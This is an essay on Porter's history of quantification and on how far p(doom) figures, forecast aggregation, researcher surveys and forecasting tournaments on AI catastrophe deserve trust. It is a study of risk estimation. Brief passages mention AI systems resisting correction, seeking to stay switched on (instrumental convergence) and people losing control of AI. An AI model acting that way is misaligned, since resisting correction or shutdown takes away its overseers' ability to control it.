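# Theodore Porter's "Trust in Numbers" and critiques of quantified AI risk

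## What Porter argued in "Trust in Numbers"

*Trust in Numbers: The Pursuit of Objectivity in Science and Public Life* is a 1995 book by Theodore Porter, a historian of science at the University of California, Los Angeles. Porter examines why numbers have authority in public life, such as why a government builds a dam because its benefit-cost ratio is above one, or a school promotes a pupil because of a test score, rather than asking an experienced engineer or teacher. He argues that officials and professions turned to numbers and fixed rules mainly when outsiders distrusted their judgment. The usual explanation is that other fields copied quantitative methods after they succeeded in physics, but Porter thinks this gets much of the history backwards. He argues that some of the methods scientists now regard as their own developed in practical settings such as accounting and administration.

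Three kinds of number now feature heavily in arguments about AI risk. A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A combined forecast is one number computed from many people's forecasts, such as their median. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to an AI model. Porter's own cases are insurance companies, audits and dams, and his argument may fit some of the AI numbers better than others, depending largely on how far a rule constrains the person who produces the number.

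### Two kinds of objectivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* defines objectivity broadly, as the idea that scientific claims, methods and results should be free of particular perspectives, value judgments, community bias and personal interests. Porter (1996) uses a narrower sense in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, an article that condenses much of the book. He leaves aside the use of "objective" to mean roughly "true" and treats it as the opposite of "subjective". He told Florin in *The Greatest Number*, a set of interviews that began in 2017, that a measurement is objective in this sense if any two experts would have come to the same result. Because experts can agree on a wrong answer, a measurement can be objective in this sense without being correct.

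Mechanical objectivity means reaching results by explicit rules that leave little room for personal judgment. Porter illustrates it with the income tax. If a government merely asked citizens for a fair share, they would dwell on their hardships and on everything else they do for society, so the government writes rules. Tax accountants look for loopholes, and the authorities respond with more rules. The alternative would be a body of "accountant-kings" who told each citizen what to pay. Porter allows that they might do a better job, but people would soon suspect them of abusing their power.

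Disciplinary objectivity is the authority a result has because trained specialists agree on it, without fixed public rules. All the sciences rely on it to some degree. Porter writes that knowledge depends on agreement within a body of "competent practitioners". These practitioners share techniques and tacit understandings that no manual fully describes. This works well in a small group whose members know one another's work. It works much less well for outsiders, who cannot easily tell whether the specialists are right or just loyal to each other.

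Porter calls numbers a technology of distance, a way to communicate with and persuade people who do not know or trust the speaker. The geographer David Livingstone highlights the book's example of the bushel in his review, *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*. In eighteenth-century Europe, each region had its own bushel and regarded it as a symbol of liberty. These local measures worked for trade between neighbours but not for merchants further afield, and it took the power of the state to impose a common measure.

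### From distrust to rules

Porter's argument starts from the standing of experts. He defines an elite as those entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest, and such people have little need of statistics. He cites the French social researcher Frédéric Le Play, who thought in 1885 that a state with a hereditary aristocracy could do without statistics because its rulers had learned to govern almost by instinct. Experts without that standing cannot simply insist on their judgment when legislators, rivals or investors challenge them, so they accept public rules. The mathematician Philip Davis (1999), in *Why Does a Public that Hates Numbers Put Up with So Many Numbers?*, quotes Porter's claim that the drive to replace personal judgment with quantitative rules "reflects weakness and vulnerability".

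Rules then add credibility, because they seem to remove the expert's influence on the result. Critics often describe cost-benefit economists as technocrats who have seized a piece of politics, and Porter partly agrees. These economists do work close to power, but others allow it because they assume that rules dictate the economists' answers. He calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Evidence that an economist has been creative with the figures is considered damning.

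The presumption is never wholly true. Somebody has to choose the categories, estimate the quantities that go into the formula and decide when a case falls outside it. Porter writes that accountants' routine computations conceal many acts of judgment, and that it takes other experts to detect violations of the rules. He treats rule-following as a matter of degree, to be established case by case, and does not conclude that rules are a sham, as if the only choices were "absolute liberty and utter constraint".

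### Actuaries and accountants

In Victorian Britain, insurance scandals serious enough to appear in Dickens's fiction led Parliament to seek a standard test of whether a company was sound. Experienced actuaries told a select committee that no such test existed. They testified that their methods could not deliver precision, that a sound company depended on judgment and discretion, and that uniform state rules might produce "uniform errors". A decade earlier, Charles Ansell had told another committee he feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant mathematician just out of university with no experience of the business. The actuaries largely got their way. The philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz, in *In Numbers We Trust*, his 1997 review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, highlights their less high-minded argument that too much openness would alarm the public,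 so regulators and companies should settle matters privately.

American accountants tried much the same defence in the 1920s and 1930s and lost. Their leaders argued that accountancy is an art of interpretation, that figures alone often mislead, and that investors would be better off relying on professional judgment. Regulators feared that without standardization investors would lose confidence in company accounts. The profession set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Audited statements therefore came to consist of standardized figures, generally without the accountant's opinion of whether the firm was financially sound. Porter adds that accountants had their own reasons to stay silent, because announcing that a client is near bankruptcy is awkward and a favourable opinion that proves wrong invites lawsuits.

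In a 1999 review essay, the sociologist Rob Hagendijk singles out this comparison as typical of the book's method. Porter asks why the American accountants failed where the British actuaries had succeeded. Both groups had technical skill and argued plausibly that rules would lose information, and scandal or crisis had damaged public confidence in both countries. Porter attributes the difference to their political positions. The actuaries could still ask Parliament to trust them as gentlemen of experience, whereas American courts and regulators would not trust accountants in the same way. The comparison is suggestive, but two professions in two countries differ in many other ways, so a pair of cases cannot isolate the cause.

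### Engineers in France and the United States

French and American engineers offer a closer comparison, since both did similar work for the state. Members of the French Corps des Ponts et Chaussées advised on roads, canals and railways, knew plenty of mathematics and wrote at length on the economics of public works. Like the actuaries, they came under pressure to turn expert judgment into rules that anyone could apply. They resisted, which Porter, in Hagendijk's summary, attributes to their position as a professional elite firmly integrated into a centralized state. They used calculation to inform their judgment, not to replace it. Mathematical ability therefore does not by itself produce mechanical objectivity.

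The US Army Corps of Engineers had no such protection. It built harbours, waterways and flood defences, and the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts, so for a long time they did not examine its figures closely. A flood control act of 1936 formally required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorize it. Similar requirements for navigation and irrigation followed within a few years. Porter does not credit the statute with any abrupt change. The Depression-era laws also brought far more money into water projects, and with it stronger opponents, who learned to argue in terms of costs and benefits.

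Electric utilities regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism. They told Congress that the Corps had overstated the dams' benefits by ignoring technicalities such as how demand for power varied over the day. Railroads, which stood to lose freight to subsidized canals, made the Corps explain how it sampled traffic and predicted freight volume, what savings it assumed over other forms of transport, and what interest rate it used. The opponents rarely won, but Porter reports that their questions made the agency's discretion very hard to defend.

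An invented example shows why the railroads asked about interest. A dam costs $10 million and yields benefits of $450,000 a year for 50 years. The analyst discounts later benefits because a future dollar is worth less than a dollar today. The present value of a yearly sum A over n years at interest rate r is A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r. At 3%, a dollar a year for 50 years is worth $25.73 today, so the benefits come to about $11.6 million and the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.16. At 4%, it is worth $21.48, so the benefits come to about $9.7 million and the ratio is 0.97. The dam therefore passes at 3% and fails at 4%, with the crossing point near 3.8%, even though an analyst using either rate has followed the rule exactly.

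Fixing the rate by law would close that gap but leave others. At 4%, an analyst could bring the dam's benefit-cost ratio back above one by raising the estimate of yearly benefits from $450,000 to $466,000, an increase of less than 4%, and few outsiders could show that the lower estimate was the honest one.

The dispute over a large dam on the Kings River in California brought this problem to Congress and the president. The Corps wanted the project for flood control. The Bureau of Reclamation, an Interior Department agency that built irrigation dams in the arid West, wanted it too. A presidential directive written for the dispute assigned the project to one agency or the other depending on whether irrigation or flood control brought the larger benefits. But the agencies counted benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps and President Franklin Roosevelt backed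 the Bureau, while large and small farmers used the rival analyses to press their own interests. By 1940 the process was out of control, and open fighting went on for more than a decade.

Officials concluded that a cost-benefit ratio settles nothing if each agency can compute it differently. The Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, pushed for uniform methods, and the agencies recruited academic economists to define and apply them. The engineers had therefore developed cost-benefit analysis under political pressure before economists took it over. This is Porter's best piece of evidence that the method did not originate in science.

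By the end, the Corps had lost part of its autonomy and its traditional way of planning. It had to use methods that its enemies could inspect and other agencies shared, and this was a real constraint even if it stopped few dams. Still, the sociologists Berman and Hirschman (2018), in *The Sociology of Quantification*, report a general suspicion among sceptics that some numbers only justify decisions people would have made anyway. The hearings lend this suspicion some support, since the challengers seldom won.

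### Physicists and psychologists

In the book's last chapter, Porter looks at high-energy physicists, who study the smallest constituents of matter. They are among the most admired scientists, but they rely more on trust within their community than on rules. As Ravetz reports in Issues in Science and Technology, the leading researchers judge a result partly by what they know of the people behind it, and refereed publication and quantitative technique are secondary. They trust selectively, and their trust rests on highly disciplined technical work by lower-status staff. This is a nearly pure case of disciplinary objectivity, and it is possible because few outsiders are in a position to challenge the physicists.

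Tests of statistical significance, which set a fixed level that a result must reach before it counts, spread first through social and biological fields. They entered psychology through educational testing and parapsychology, where researchers who claimed to have found telepathy needed all the evidence of objectivity they could get. One edition of the American Psychological Association's publication manual told authors to treat a significance test like an income tax return: "Take what's coming to you, but no more." Porter observes that standardized measures in medicine and schooling also moved power from doctors and teachers to regulators and administrators.

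### What Porter does not claim

Porter's argument does not imply that the numbers are false, and a calculation that an agency adopted under political pressure may still be the best estimate available. Porter closes the 1996 article by denying that modern methods of quantification are "evil or false". In the book, as Livingstone quotes him, he insists that people who make science "cannot make it however they choose", because nature constrains them. He also grants that psychologists and sociologists had good scientific reasons to use statistics.

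Porter does not think expert discretion is generally better, either. When Florin asked about the harm that deciding by numbers can do to people, Porter warned against idealizing a welfare system in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. He said such officials may favour people whose suffering they happen to see, and that the system is especially bad for people whom others regard as different. Rules, he said, enforce "a kind of equality", though he would let professional discretion temper them. Ravetz makes a similar point about Britain. He blames the "mad cow" epidemic largely on complacency in government, which under the closed and informal British style had not even created a database of affected herds.

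In the interviews, Porter put more stress on another weakness of rules, which is that people change their behaviour to suit the measure they know others will use to judge them. He spoke of "spaces of exploitable ambiguity" and gave the example of General Electric, whose accountants shifted money between categories to beat analysts' expectations until the company had to correct its earnings and pay a $50 million fine. He said that an indicator that gives useful feedback will often perform terribly once people are rewarded for conforming to it.

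### Reception and objections

The book won the Ludwik Fleck Prize in 1997 and drew more than forty reviews. Hagendijk found that many reviewers liked it, while "some despise it". Its standing has since grown. Berman and Hirschman judged that the sociology of quantification still lacked a common theoretical language, and that the closest thing to one was the "universal reference" to *Trust in Numbers*. In *Ted's Numbers*, a collection for Porter's retirement, Wise, Morgan and colleagues call the thesis "thoroughly counterintuitive" and describe Porter as a founder of the field. That volume is a tribute by friends, but one contributor, Fabrice Bardet, credits Porter specifically with bringing statistics and accounting under a single sociological view, which French scholars took up.

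Ravetz praised the book and extended its argument into a harsher criticism. He wrote that when analysts do not reveal the uncertainty in their inputs, the outputs become meaningless, and people who trust them anyway have entered the realm of pseudo-science. His example was the calculations behind the US Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Ravetz's claim is about the quality of numbers, whereas Porter mostly explains why people accept them. These are separate questions, since a weak profession may produce sound figures. As a remedy, Ravetz pointed to environmental risk assessment, where he said everyone knows that values and assumptions influence the results, and the field is stronger for admitting it. An analyst of the invented dam could do the same by printing both ratios.

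Another objection raised against the book is that Porter uses distrust to explain nearly everything but hardly explains the distrust itself. He traces American distrust to a fragmented political system and does not go much further. He attributes the spread of statistics in medicine to distance and distrust between researchers and practitioners. This explanation is thin, because a controlled trial can also detect what a doctor's experience misses. At worst, the reasoning would be circular, because the historian would infer distrust from the same fixed rules that distrust is meant to explain.

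There is a good reply to this objection in the case of the engineers. The hostile testimony of railroads and utilities and the feud between two agencies are on record independently of the methods that followed, so Porter does not have to infer distrust from the rules. The British actuaries also support him, because they faced suspicion after the scandals and still escaped uniform rules. Distrust alone is therefore not enough, and the experts must also be too weak to resist. The objection still largely holds for medicine. Porter's thesis explains why some professions bind themselves to rigid procedures more convincingly than it explains why they count things at all. He concedes as much about accountants, writing that "where there is money there are bound to be numbers".

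## Personal probabilities of AI catastrophe

A p(doom) is a person's subjective probability of AI catastrophe, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly they expect it. People who state one have no formula to follow, whereas the Army Corps of Engineers had one, even if it left room for discretion. Estimates of p(doom) vary widely. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of stating such figures, gives roughly 95–100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, around 10–20% for the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen.

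### What the number leaves out

Two people who both put the probability of AI "doom" at 10% may have different events in mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the term generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability. These outcomes don't always occur together. Humanity might recover from a collapse, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could permanently lose control of their future through gradual institutional change, without any catastrophe.

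The probability of catastrophe also depends on the period it covers. A steady risk of 0.2% a year comes to about 2% over a decade and 14% over 75 years, and a figure quoted without a date could refer to either period. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoided this problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by asking about catastrophe before 2070. In May 2022 he put the probability at more than 10%.

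It is harder to tell which policies a forecaster assumes. Someone who expects governments to step in may give a low figure while thinking the technology extremely dangerous. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, which reused a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers with the word "unimpeded" added. The audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The added word cannot explain the whole gap, because the audience had chosen to attend the event and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

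### The case against using it in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such probabilities. They do not mind people forecasting AI extinction as an academic exercise or for private decisions. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, especially when the policy is burdensome and the burden falls much more heavily on some people than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory or showing a good record on other forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is possible for AI extinction.

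Leaving AI development unrestricted is also a policy, however, and it too depends on some estimate of the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. On this view, officials who must choose have to work with rough and contested expert judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and they recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One commenter asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. The question is fair because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, and they leave the defence of that comparative estimate to a later essay.

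Their premise is still sound, though limited, because people subject to a law can reasonably ask for more than a forecaster's hunch. Relying on hunches is worse when the stakes are this high. In simple expected-value terms, a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths and a 0.01% chance to 800,000, so choosing one guess over another could change spending a hundredfold. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that governments do not need this arithmetic. They prepare for pandemics without agreeing on one probability, and they can fund several approaches at once and prefer cheap, reversible steps.

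### Past cases and one-off events

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident rate among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a frequency. For human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. They grant that the difference from other forecasts is one of degree, since analysts always choose a reference class partly by intuition. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who thought that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement.

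Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asks for the probability of heads for a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias, and an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The answer is 50% each time, although the person answering knows much more about the fair coin. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and does not have to show how much anyone knows, which people can ask about separately.

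Alexander also argues that numbers for one-off events are useful. If a team of forecasters with a strong record gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader who uses that number will do better over the long run than one who picks a number at random. For AI, he starts from the fact that most technologies do not destroy the world, then adjusts because AI seems more likely to do so than a minor invention such as a new way of cracking walnuts. He argues that a percentage expresses the resulting estimate more clearly than a phrase like "fairly unlikely".

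Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with this defence. They object that extinction forecasts are unreliable in practice, though they allow that this could change. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Alexander shows that a p(doom) is meaningful, but his evidence that forecasters are accurate comes from frequent events whose outcomes are soon known, and he concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly.

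His argument about words is stronger. Carlsmith likewise gave numbers because he thought they would make disagreement more productive than a phrase such as "significant risk" would. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who bewildered experts by describing herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But the example partly undercuts their point, because if Khan had just called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed how differently she used the word. Narayanan and Kapoor also use a number to make their own disagreement clear, remarking that 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimist.

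### Deriving a number from theory

Theory can help analysts estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, such as a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests to help estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Analysts can also set a baseline without human action by estimating how likely an impact is if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that AI has no such baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable in the ordinary course of building products.

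Carlsmith broke the argument into premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them, which lets critics see which step to attack. He warned, though, that the result may depend on the number of premises, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Five premises at 80% each give 33%, and eight give 17%, so an author can halve the estimate by splitting the same argument into more premises. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises a related problem using a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. He argues that someone with no opinion about any of the layers should consider doom more likely than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to each other.

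*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that evidence could not settle the probability of AI catastrophe even for an ideal reasoner. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on a theory after seeing evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under that theory divided by its probability under a rival theory. If one theory predicts doom and the other a good outcome, but both predict the history of AI so far equally well, the ratio is 1. That history then leaves a person's odds unchanged, whether they began at 1 to 99 or at even odds.

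A commenter objected that ordinary facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics already provide plenty of relevant evidence. The post's author replied that more data helps only if rival theories make different predictions about it. That is correct, but such theories often do make different predictions about events well before any catastrophe. For example, a theory that capable models resist correction predicts different laboratory results from a theory that they do not. The Cosmos Institute essay recommends replacing p(doom) with testable claims of this kind. Such tests could change the probability considerably without ever establishing it as firmly as orbital mechanics establishes the risk from an asteroid.

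### Judging forecasters by their record

A forecaster who cannot explain a number might still deserve trust because of a good record. Researchers measure that record with a scoring rule, a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a score closer to zero is better. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and it rains, the Brier score is 0.04 and the logarithmic score is −0.22. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.64 and −1.61. Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

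Rare events make forecasts hard to score, because a forecast of 0% for something that then happens receives an infinitely bad logarithmic score, while too high a forecast for a rare event is penalized very little. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range. They overstate this a little, as they partly admit in a note, because a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. Someone evenly split between 0.1% and 10% should report about 5%, which is the right probability given those beliefs.

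Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. Both know the exact probabilities of the events they forecast, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports these probabilities unchanged. G does too, except that it never reports less than 1%, so it exaggerates any risk below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts F would need to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

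G's floor is ε, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below the floor. Averaged over all events, F's expected lead is on the order of ε² with the logarithmic score and ε³ with the Brier score. Each forecaster's scores have a variance of about 0.1, so chance moves an average over N events by about √(0.1/N). For F's lead to be distinguishable from chance, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², with the Brier score.

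These enormous figures depend on F and G answering different questions. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, a case the essay does not work out. When F and G answer the same questions, their forecasts are identical on 99% of them, and their scores on those cancel. With the logarithmic score, F's average lead is about ε²/4 and the variance of the score difference is about ε²/4. With the Brier score, the lead is about ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3. For F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, N has to be about 1.645² times the variance divided by the square of the lead. This is 10.8/ε² for the logarithmic score and 8.1/ε² for the Brier score, or roughly 10⁵ questions with either.

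| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all with true probability below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 10⁸ | about 108,000 | about 1,100 |
| Brier | about 10¹² | about 81,000 | about 800 |

This is still far more than any tournament offers. Of 100,000 questions, about 1,000 would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen, so the comparison would depend on those five or so events. A contest restricted to rare events would need only about a thousand questions, as the last column shows, so Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "empirically undetectable" is too strong. But that contest would have to use events such as earthquakes or bank failures, and doing well on them would not show much skill at forecasting extinction from AI. This objection is a better argument than the calculation, and Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate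 it with a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year.

### Three numbers in place of one

A single probability can hide how little its author knows, and one remedy is to report more numbers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes three that add up to one, representing the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it and ignorance. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star, which he calls Belief, is 1/6. The evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Plausibility is one minus the evidence against, or 4/6. He calculates the probability from the known sides alone, dividing the evidence for by the sum of the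 evidence for and against, which gives 1/3.

Under this rule, a p(doom) of 0.25 fits both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first triplet describes someone who claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the second describes someone who knows almost nothing and, with a Plausibility of 0.997, cannot rule catastrophe out. An official would want to know which of the two gave the estimate. Lohn also shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could in theory agree completely on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it and their own ignorance.

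Many risk specialists would keep the single number. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports that they often recommend subjective probabilities where knowledge is lacking, provided everyone reads them as statements of an assessor's beliefs. Lohn would also keep probabilities, but he wants policymakers to ask two more questions after hearing one. Alexander gives similar advice, which is to ask people how much they know.

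Adding more numbers only partly resolves Porter's worry. The triplet makes the speaker's ignorance explicit, much as Ravetz wanted analysts to do with uncertain inputs. But all three entries are still judgments, and the rules for handling them leave analysts plenty of discretion. An analyst who split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of about 0.5 instead of 0.25. In Lohn's own example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If the analyst treats the rest of their confidence as ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If the analyst treats it as certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the combined Belief is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on the combination rule. Lohn acknowledges the problem and calls both probabilities and his alternatives "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

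### Applying Porter's test

Published work that applies Porter directly to p(doom) is hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and *Not Even Wrong* make arguments that resemble Porter's but do not name him. The computer scientist Ben Recht cites *Trust in Numbers* in *The Quantification Trap* (2026), but he writes about metrics in general. In his account, experts summarize a messy situation in numbers so that distant decision-makers can follow it. People come to see the numbers as objective, then as authoritative, and finally try to maximize them. A p(doom) fits only the later stages of this account, because nobody counted anything to produce it.

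Writing on philanthropy offers related arguments. The Hedgehog Review (2024) used Porter's "technology of distance" to explain the turn to metrics in charitable giving. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, cite Porter in passing and include AI safety among their cases. They studied how effective altruists, who try to direct donations where they do the most good, rank causes. They found that the criteria looked rigid but "largely accommodate the subjective preferences" of the people applying them. That finding concerns rankings of causes rather than p(doom), but the complaint is similar.

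By Porter's definitions, a p(doom) lacks mechanical objectivity because no rule produces it, and it lacks disciplinary objectivity because the specialists do not agree. *Trust in Data Science* (2020) quotes Porter's description of quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Someone who announces a p(doom), by contrast, visibly decides, and uses a number to ask for the sort of trust that the Victorian actuaries asked of Parliament.

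Producing estimates by a fixed rule would not necessarily make them better. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the same survey question, asked under a fixed procedure. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. Anyone could repeat the procedure and expect roughly the same result, which makes it more objective in Porter's sense than any human p(doom). But Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing published polls and other human writing, so their agreement adds little or no independent evidence.

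The Porter-style criticism survives only in part, as the claim that a p(doom), which is not produced by rules, gains authority from numbers that are. *Not Even Wrong* contrasts it with the tables of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his sums. There is some evidence that numerical form alone influences people. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang et al., 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants, in which people choosing between options favoured the one that was better on whichever quality was given as a number. None of the experiments concerned AI, and the researchers attribute the effect to numbers being easier to compare, whereas Porter's point is about rules and trust.

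People who state these figures often claim less authority for them than others do. Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". But others can repeat a figure without its caveats. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) took its estimates from a list on the website of the campaign group PauseAI and split them into four component probabilities, for which no expert had given figures. The paper calls the components rough guesses and declines to make predictions from them. It then uses them in a formal model to calculate how much a social planner should pay to bring p(doom) to zero.

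## Combined forecasts from surveys and tournaments

A p(doom) depends on one person's judgment. One remedy is to ask many people under a published procedure and combine their answers into one number. In a survey, the organizers send the same question to everyone on a list and compute the median or mean of the replies. In a tournament, participants may spend weeks on the questions, read one another's arguments, revise their forecasts and win money for accuracy. In both cases the organizers choose the participants, the wording and the formula for combining answers, but each participant still has to judge, without a rule, whether the evidence supports a forecast of 2% or 20%.

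### The choice of formula

Suppose five people put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 10% and 40%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, and the mean is 10.3%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back into a probability, which here is about 1.9%. The same answers can therefore produce combined forecasts that differ tenfold, depending on the formula.

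| Five forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 10%, 40% | 1% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| The same, but the highest is 80% | 1% | 18.3% | 2.7% |
| The same, but the lowest is 0.0001% | 1% | 10.3% | 0.5% |

There is a case for each formula. An official who believes that one of the five people is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean. The median prevents a single careless or eccentric answer from dominating. The geometric mean of odds makes sense if forecasters can tell one in a thousand from one in a million, though a single answer of 0% makes it zero. The choice also matters with real data. The median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment among 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 was 5%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a mean of 16.2% for the same group.

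### Asking AI researchers

Those researchers were among the 2,778 people with publications at leading AI venues whom Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Randomly chosen groups answered different wordings of similar questions, and their forecasts differed greatly. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance of the same for every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. People who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put human-level AI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

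AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it tests questions on people who think aloud as they answer, keeps several wordings because earlier rounds showed that wording affects the answers, and asks almost identical questions each time. Repeating the questions makes changes between rounds easier to trust than any single date. The forecast for machines that can do all tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That 13-year drop is better evidence that opinion changed than 2047 is of when such machines will arrive.

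The low response rate is harder to fix. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports about 20,000 invitations, so roughly one researcher in seven replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought they took the "AI-doomer" perspective for granted. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This eases concern about differences between groups, but people may still have declined because of their opinion of the questions, as Dietterich did.

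Smaller surveys have the same difficulty. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that Field also belonged to. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts. Only 21% of the sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Reading about safety may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it, and a single survey cannot separate these two effects.

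AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the series' 2024 round. Its subtitle sums up the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on threats to humanity. In the first of four stages, participants gave their forecasts privately. They then worked in teams, where they explained their reasoning in writing and revised their forecasts. They could win prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

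A forecaster who correctly predicts extinction by 2100 can't be paid then for being right, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Hadshar describes this method in an account written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts. They earned larger rewards the closer their predictions were to the others' forecasts.

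| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, first private forecast | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI, final forecast | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI, final forecast of the best fifth at reciprocal scoring | 0.088% | 0.24% |

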